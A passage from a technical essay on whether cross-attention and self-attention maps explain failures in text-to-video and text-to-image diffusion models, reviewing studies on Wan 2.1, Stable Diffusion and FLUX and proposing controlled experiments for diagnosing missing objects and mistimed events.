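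But a repair can work for reasons other than the proposed one. Rewriting the prompts improved the score even more without changing the position encoding, so clips can become more sensible in more than one way. Li and colleagues attribute that gain mainly to the model following its instructions better. The share of clips that matched their prompts rose from 54 to 80 percent with rewriting but only to 57 percent with weaker anchoring, so the two changes seem to work differently.

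Comparing types of material gives a sharper test of the explanation for the stuck ball. If it is right, anchoring should matter most when a solid object has to travel a long way and least when one fluid mixes with another. The results for the fine-tuned models fit this well. Weaker anchoring raised the score from 28 to 35 percent for two solids and from 39 to 50 percent for a solid and a fluid, but left it at 46 percent for two fluids. Without fine-tuning, however, the score for two fluids also rose, from 37 to 44 percent, which the explanation doesn't obviously account for.

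Li and colleagues also let the model learn the scaling for each head. About half of the heads weakened the anchoring and half strengthened it, and the physics hardly improved. If strong anchoring were simply a flaw, one might expect training to reduce it. Li and colleagues argue that motion makes up a small part of what the training loss measures, so training does little to correct the anchoring. That is plausible, but attending to the same place is also useful for everything that stands still, which is most of the picture in most clips.

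RoPE may not be the whole cause either. DiffTrack found the same pattern in some layers of CogVideoX-2B, which uses a sinusoidal position encoding instead, according to *Motion Concept Unlearning in Video Diffusion Models*. But *DiTraj* (2025) provides independent evidence that spatial position codes affect attention between frames. It gives the tokens of a chosen object the same row and column codes in every frame during the early steps, which raises the attention between them and helps steer the object along a set path.

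Li and colleagues show that the repair improves the basketball's path, but they don't report whether the lower candidate in frame 14 now stays the stronger one. Two more tests would help: applying the same scaling only in late steps, which should improve the path little, and strengthening anchoring in early steps, which should leave more balls in the air. For now, the repair is good evidence that the position encoding influences the physics of Wan's clips, and weaker evidence that early frames cause the failures by making later frames follow them too closely.

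### Heads that carry motion to another video

*Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* tests the links between frames by using them to copy movement. The researchers take a reference video, such as one of a car turning, and use a different prompt to generate a clip meant to move in the same way. During denoising, they use the attention between frames to measure how patches shift, and adjust the latent until its patches shift roughly as those in the reference do.

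In CogVideoX, motion fidelity, which measures how closely the new movement follows the reference, depended on the choice of heads. It was 66.2 with the heads that mainly connect frames, 63.1 with all heads, and 53.6 with the heads that mainly work within a frame. The gap between the first two scores is small compared with the effect of other settings. Using 10 optimisation steps instead of 12 lowered the score from 66.2 to 50.1, and using 15 lowered it to 56.0. The results support a difference between heads that connect frames and heads that don't, but they hardly support a precise ranking.

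The shifts contain information that a word map lacks. If a ball spins on the spot, the map for "ball" stays the same in every frame, while links between patches could in principle show the rotation. A viewer also can't tell from a word map alone whether a car is driving forwards or the camera is moving backwards past it, and would have to work that out from the background.

Self-attention maps are also limited, because they don't identify what is moving. When the researchers relied on raw attention between frames, the model sometimes transferred an object's movement to the background, and in one such case the object disappeared. The researchers corrected this with a second set of features that match patches by what they depict. A good explanation of "the penguin walks" probably needs both kinds of map, one to find the penguin and the other to follow its parts.

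Even accurate links don't guarantee sensible motion. In one reported failure, a penguin walked like the bear in the reference video. Such clips can score higher on motion fidelity because they follow the reference so strictly.

### Physical plausibility in the hidden states

A model could also contain information about whether a motion is possible without that information appearing in an attention map. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, looked for such information with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors. Their test videos came in pairs, one physically possible and one impossible, such as a video in which an object vanishes behind a screen. They obtained the internal vectors for these videos by running the generation process backwards, from the finished clip towards noise.

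For Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, the probes identified the possible videos with an average accuracy of 81.3 percent, where guessing would give 50. The same kind of probe on V-JEPA 2, a model trained to predict missing parts of videos, reached 71.4 percent. On the compressed latents, before the transformer processed them, the probes did no better than chance, so the transformer must have made the information accessible, although nobody trained it to judge physics. In simple simulated clips of a thrown ball, probes also recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly and its starting speed fairly well.

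No word's attention map could show this result, because "physically possible" isn't in the prompt, and the map for "ball" can look equally good in both videos of a pair. However, *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) notes that linear probes measure "what a fixed readout can decode, not what a model uses". Wan can therefore contain a usable signal of plausibility and still generate a video in which a basketball stays in the air.

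Esmati and colleagues looked for a causal role by adding noise to one layer at a time while the model generated clips. In Wan, the probes were most accurate around layer 22, but noise damaged plausibility most in the first nine layers, especially layers 3 to 5. So the layer where a property is easiest to read is a poor guide to where it arises. Damage to an early layer also passes through all the later ones, which could make early layers look important for almost any property. The researchers measured the damage with the probes, so the probes' errors also affect the test's results. They describe their results as largely correlational.

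The signal also depends on the number of steps used to run the model backwards. With 100 steps the probes reached 82 percent, but with 20 steps they fell to 57 percent, even though the reconstructed videos still looked faithful. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the physical information belongs to the exact path between noise and video. Numerical errors from the larger steps may also obscure it.

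*Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) comes closer to ordinary generation. It describes a small network that uses a video model's features, while the clip is still noisy, to predict how plausible the finished clip will be. Dropping the lowest-scoring candidates early made the finished clips more plausible without retraining the video model. A word's attention map from the same step probably couldn't replace this network, because the map can show a clear bright spot for a ball whether it is about to land or hang in the air.

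## Whether the maps reveal why a video fails to follow its prompt

People mostly want an explanation when a clip has gone wrong. For example, the dog they asked for is missing, a clock and a backpack have merged, or the explosion comes in the first second instead of the last. If word maps explain how a prompt shapes a video, they should help people decide what to change before the next attempt. Most research on such failures uses image generators, although some of the work on timing uses Wan 2.1.

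### The map of a missing frog

In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that name two things, of which Stable Diffusion 1.4 often draws only one. In one of their pictures, the cat appeared but the frog didn't. The map for "cat" highlighted the cat, but the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant parts of the picture, and they call such maps misleading.

That judgement assumes that a map is meant to show where the named object is. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the frog map is implausible but may still be faithful, because the model did give the word weight in those places, even though no frog appeared. Drawing the "cat" and "frog" maps on the same scale, instead of scaling each to its own maximum, would at least show whether "frog" ever received much weight.

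The repair that Chefer and colleagues propose rests on the idea that each named thing needs at least one patch where its word dominates. During the first 25 of 50 denoising steps, they average the maps over heads and layers, blur them slightly, and find the highest value for each named thing. The word with the lowest peak determines the loss:

loss = 1 − (peak of the most neglected word's map)

They then shift the latent to reduce this loss. At three of the steps, they repeat the shift up to 20 times if necessary, to bring the peak to 0.05, then 0.5, then 0.8. When 65 people compared four methods, they chose these pictures as the best match for the prompt in 91 percent of votes for pairs of animals, and in about 77 percent for prompts that included objects.

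After the repair, the frog appeared and its map lay on it. Chefer and colleagues conclude that the maps now count as a faithful explanation, but the match can't establish that. The procedure pushes the map for "frog" to have a high peak, so a bright spot is expected. The frog's appearance at that spot is more interesting, but the cat's map already lay on the cat, so this is the same kind of evidence. It describes an object the model succeeded in drawing, and doesn't explain why the model left the frog out of the original picture.

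Their appendix also shows that a bright map doesn't guarantee that the object appears. Without the blurring, the map for "crown" reached a very high value on a small spot on a rabbit's head, but the model drew no full crown. Multiplying the existing weights of neglected words, as Hertz and colleagues did to add snow to a mountain, often failed to bring back the missing object. Chefer and colleagues explain that an object missing from the picture has no location where extra weight could strengthen it. If so, the map for a missing frog doesn't show, even faintly, where the frog should have gone.

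### Predicting a failure from early maps

*Diffusion Probe* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats a scattered early attention map as a warning that an object may be missing from the final image. The maps in its examples come from step 5 of 25 in the image generator FLUX. For a prompt about a child surrounded by building blocks, the map for the blocks was scattered, and the model drew no blocks. Every object in a prompt about a woman carrying bananas on her hat had a compact map, and all of them appeared in the image.

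Cui and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate the score that the finished picture will get from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences. The network's input is the maps of all the words in the prompt, taken from about ten layers at a single step. They used 15,000 prompts for training and 5,000 others for testing. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and actual scores.

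| Step, out of 25 | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

For FLUX at step 5, the network also reached an AUC of 0.88, which means it ranks a randomly chosen picture from the better-scoring half above one from the worse-scoring half 88 percent of the time. Cui and colleagues chose test pictures to cover a wide range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

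These figures measure overall quality, so a picture can score badly for a flaw unrelated to the prompt, such as a distorted hand. The evidence linking scattered maps to missing objects consists of examples, and they are inconsistent. When a model drew fewer objects than the prompt asked for, the attention typically collapsed onto a single region, so a compact map can also accompany a failure.

Some of the network's accuracy may come from differences between prompts. A prompt with five objects is harder than a prompt with one, and its maps probably look different regardless of the seed. Choosing among ten seeds for the same prompt removes this difference. The network's choices raised the average ImageReward score from 0.71 to 0.82 for Stable Diffusion XL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 for FLUX. The maps therefore contain some information about the individual run, but how much is hard to say without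 knowing the score of the best seed in each set.

Even if the map predicted the failure perfectly, it would not show the cause. The scattered map may have prevented the building blocks from forming, or the starting noise may have had no suitable place for them and so caused both the scattered map and the empty floor. Someone who only wants a good picture can stop the run and try another seed without knowing which explanation is right, but someone deciding whether to reword the prompt needs to know.

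### Why the maps of related words overlap

Tang and colleagues found a more specific sign of failure, which is overlap between the attention maps for two things named in a prompt. They generated 1,000 images from prompts that each named two things. Half the prompts used pairs from the same category, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and half used unrelated pairs, such as "a cake and a bus". Stable Diffusion drew both things for 52 percent of the related pairs and 61 percent of the unrelated ones. The maps overlapped by an average of 46.7 percent for related pairs and 22.9 percent for unrelated ones. Depending on the type of pair, the model drew both things 72 to 78 percent of the time when the overlap was below 40 percent, but only 10 to 36 percent of the time when it was above 60 percent.

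The overlap could be a result of the failure. If the model draws only a giraffe, the map for "zebra" may land on the giraffe because nothing else in the picture resembles a zebra. Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu (2024), in *Text Embedding is Not All You Need*, found a cause that exists before the picture does. If two words had identical keys, their maps would coincide even over pure noise. Under some simplifying assumptions, Kim and colleagues derive

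similarity of two maps = exp(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between the two keys, with more importance given to directions in which the queries vary a lot. For d² = 0.2 the similarity is 0.90, and for d² = 4 it is 0.14. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, words with similar text vectors did have similar maps at the first denoising step, and the correlation weakened as the picture took shape.

This is a problem for prompts like "a black car and a white clock". The maps for "white" and "clock" should overlap, while those for "car" and "clock" should not. But the vectors of words that belong together were no more similar than the vectors of the two objects. The text encoder's own attention did link "white" to "clock", but its output barely reflected this link. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because the encoder gives its start token about 20 times as much attention as other tokens. When they adjusted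 the latent so that the similarities between maps followed the encoder's attention, the share of correct answers to questions about the pictures rose from 79 to 83 percent.

Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem*, call overlap between objects' attention maps the root cause of missing objects. They measured how weak the maps were, how spread out they were, and how much they overlapped on 190 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Overlap correlated best with whether both objects appeared. Adjusting the latent to move the centres of the two maps apart raised human ratings of whether the objects were present by 23 percentage points.

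Calling overlap the "root cause" is too strong if the overlap comes partly from similar text vectors. Chefer and colleagues also brought back missing objects by strengthening the weakest map, so a repair can succeed without showing what the original fault was. Marioriyad and colleagues themselves describe a case in which an unlucky seed made the attention to "bird" fade. Overlap also doesn't always lead to failure. In Wan, the maps for "cat" and "ball" overlapped, but both things were in the clip. Wan uses a different text encoder from Stable Diffusion, so the results on similar text vectors may not apply to it.

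It would help to know when a failed run departs from a successful one. *Enhancing Semantic Fidelity in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhang, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) compared the attention weights from two seeds for the prompt "A painting of an elephant with glasses". The weights looked alike at the first step, but by step 24 "elephant" dominated in the run that produced no glasses. By then the picture may already have contained an elephant without glasses, and the weights may only have reflected what was already there.

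Their repair is more informative about causes than most, because it changes the weights and leaves the latent to follow. They add a smooth adjustment S to the attention scores:

softmax((QKᵀ + S)/√d)

Zhang and colleagues choose S so that each thing named in the prompt gets a region of high weight while the maps change as little as possible. They report that the resulting pictures matched their prompts better than those from competing methods, which supports the view that the weights help determine whether the glasses appear.

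A word map seems to come closest to a correct diagnosis in an experiment on adjectives by Tang and colleagues. For "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" spread far beyond the shovel, and the shed didn't look clean. When Tang and colleagues kept all the cross-attention weights fixed and changed "rusty" to "wooden", the shed turned wooden too, which confirmed that the adjective was affecting the background, as the map had suggested. They show only a few such examples and don't measure whether the background changed most where the map was brightest.

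### Steering when a thing appears

In video, a prompt can also fail because something appears at the wrong time. Schiber, Lindenbaum and Schwartz (2025), in *TempoControl*, use word maps to correct this in Wan 2.1, mainly in the version with 1.3 billion parameters. For a dog that should appear only in the second half of a clip, the method works as follows:

1. It averages the weights for "dog" over all heads and layers.
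2. It adds up the weights within each latent frame, which gives a curve of the word's attention over time. It leaves out the first frame, where the values are unstable.
3. It calculates the correlation between this curve and the wanted timing, which is 0 for frames without the dog and 1 for frames with it.
4. It shifts the latent to raise the correlation, up to ten times per step, during the first five denoising steps.

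Suppose a clip has four latent frames and the target timing is (0, 0, 1, 1). An attention curve of (0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4) has a correlation of 0.45 with this target, and (0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4) has a correlation of 1. But (0.001, 0.001, 0.004, 0.004) also has a correlation of 1, even though the word receives hardly any weight. Schiber and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards high weights in the frames where the dog should be visible and penalises them in the other frames. Another term keeps the map from spreading over the whole frame while the dog is visible.

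They compared the method with ordinary generation, using prompts that stated the timing in words. A detection program checked which frames showed the objects. For movements, a clip counted as correct if its strongest motion came during the second that the prompt named.

| Correct timing, percent | Timing in the prompt only | With TempoControl |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 63.9 | 83.6 |
| Two objects | 37.5 | 53.2 |
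| Movement | 19 | 54 |

When people compared steered and ordinary clips with one or two objects, they preferred the timing of the steered clip in 62 percent of cases, preferred the timing of the ordinary clip in 17 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. The gain for one object was smaller in CogVideoX-2B, from 58.2 to 63.8 percent.

Schiber and colleagues learned something about the cause without using maps, by removing phrases such as "in the third second" from the prompts. Wan's accuracy was then 65.2 percent, slightly higher than with the phrases, so the model was evidently making almost no use of the timing instructions. A map for "dog" could show that the dog would appear too early, but not that the model had not used the phrase meant to delay it.

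### Does successful steering make the map a cause?

To raise the weights for "dog" in the second half of the clip, the optimisation must change the latent there, perhaps by making it look more like the beginnings of a dog. All the layers can then develop this into a dog, whatever effect the weights for the word have. The map may have served only to measure progress, and the same may be true of the experiment in which Motamed and colleagues moved a burger across the frame.

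The optimisation also affects more than timing. Schiber and colleagues mention shifts in colour, and when they used the correlation alone, a keyboard turned into a laptop. In a separate test that required two objects to stay visible throughout, the share of clips with substantial motion fell from 30 to 19 percent.

The paper's appendix gives better evidence by comparing TempoControl with Dense Diffusion, a method that masks the attention weights directly according to the wanted timing. Dense Diffusion reached 77.9 percent accuracy for one object, against 63.9 for the prompt alone and 82.5 for a version of TempoControl that optimises over ten steps. The masking caused visual artefacts, which can hide an object from the detection program and make frames look correctly empty. But accuracy also rose from 60.5 to 69.6 percent in the frames where the object should have been visible, which missed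 detections can't explain. The attention weights themselves therefore seem to partly control when an object appears in Wan's videos.

Swapping the cross-attention weights between a steered run and an ordinary one would show how much of TempoControl's success comes from the weights. A researcher could save the weights from a steered clip and use them in an ordinary run that starts from the original noise. The reverse test would use the steered latent with the weights from the ordinary run. If the dog arrived late only in the first test, the weights would account for most of the effect. If it arrived late only in the second, the changes to the latent would be enough without the steered weights.

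### Two cats instead of a cat and a dog

Suppose someone asks Wan for "a cat and a dog on a lawn" and gets two cats. The map for "dog" could be faint everywhere, which would suggest that the word had little influence. It could cover both cats, which would fit the idea that the two words are too similar for the model to keep apart. Or it could lie mainly on the second cat, which might mean that the word led the model to add a second animal but didn't determine its species.

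If the map for "dog" lies on the second cat, the user can compare the weights of "cat" and "dog" there on the same scale. If "cat" receives 0.25 and "dog" 0.15, the words may be competing. But the model might also have drawn the second cat for another reason, and the key for "dog" might match anything with four legs and fur.

Other causes are possible. The starting noise may have favoured two similar shapes, or the text encoder may have mixed "cat" into the vector for "dog". The prompt as a whole may also have too little influence. *Motif-Video 2B* reports that when text cross-attention was switched off in 16 blocks of its video model, "A green bird" produced green leaves and no bird, and a clock and a backpack merged into one object.

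Finally, the model may have ignored the difficult part of the prompt. *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures* (2026) describes a simple check, which is to delete that part and generate the clip again. A prompt for a sandcastle that a wave flattens late in the clip produced the same scene as a prompt for a sandcastle on a beach. The same check works for a prompt with a cat and a dog, although that combination is much more common.

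New runs can separate many of these causes. Each run should start from the same noise as the original it is compared with, except in the first row, where the seed changes. The user should repeat the comparisons with perhaps 20 seeds.

| New run | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt with other seeds | The dog usually appears | The original noise was unlucky |
| "a cat on a lawn" | Two cats again | "dog" had little effect |
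| "a cat on a lawn" | One cat | "dog" added an animal but didn't determine its species |
| "a dog on a lawn" | No dog | The problem doesn't depend on the word "cat" |
| "a bicycle and a dog on a lawn" | The dog appears | "cat" and "dog" interfere with each other |
| The same prompt with stronger guidance | The dog appears | The prompt had too little influence |

Suppose the dog appears with only 4 of 20 seeds. Removing "dog" from the prompt usually leaves one cat, and replacing "cat" with "bicycle" makes the dog appear with 18 seeds. Bad luck is then unlikely to explain the missing dog, and the word "dog" clearly has an effect. The remaining suspicion is that "cat" interferes with "dog", either in the text encoder or when the two words compete for attention.

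To tell these apart, the user can rerun the original prompt and noise and, during the first few steps, move some of the attention weight from "cat" to "dog" at the video tokens where the map for "dog" was bright. If the second cat became a dog, competition for attention would be a good explanation of the failure. If it stayed a cat, they could replace the vector for "dog" with one encoded from a prompt without "cat", as in the token swaps described earlier. If the second animal was still a cat, it might be taking its appearance from the first through self-attention.

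The map contributes to this diagnosis by showing where to change the weights. Testing whether that location matters requires another control, in which the user makes the same change over an empty part of the lawn. If this turned the second cat into a dog just as often, the location from the map would have made no difference.
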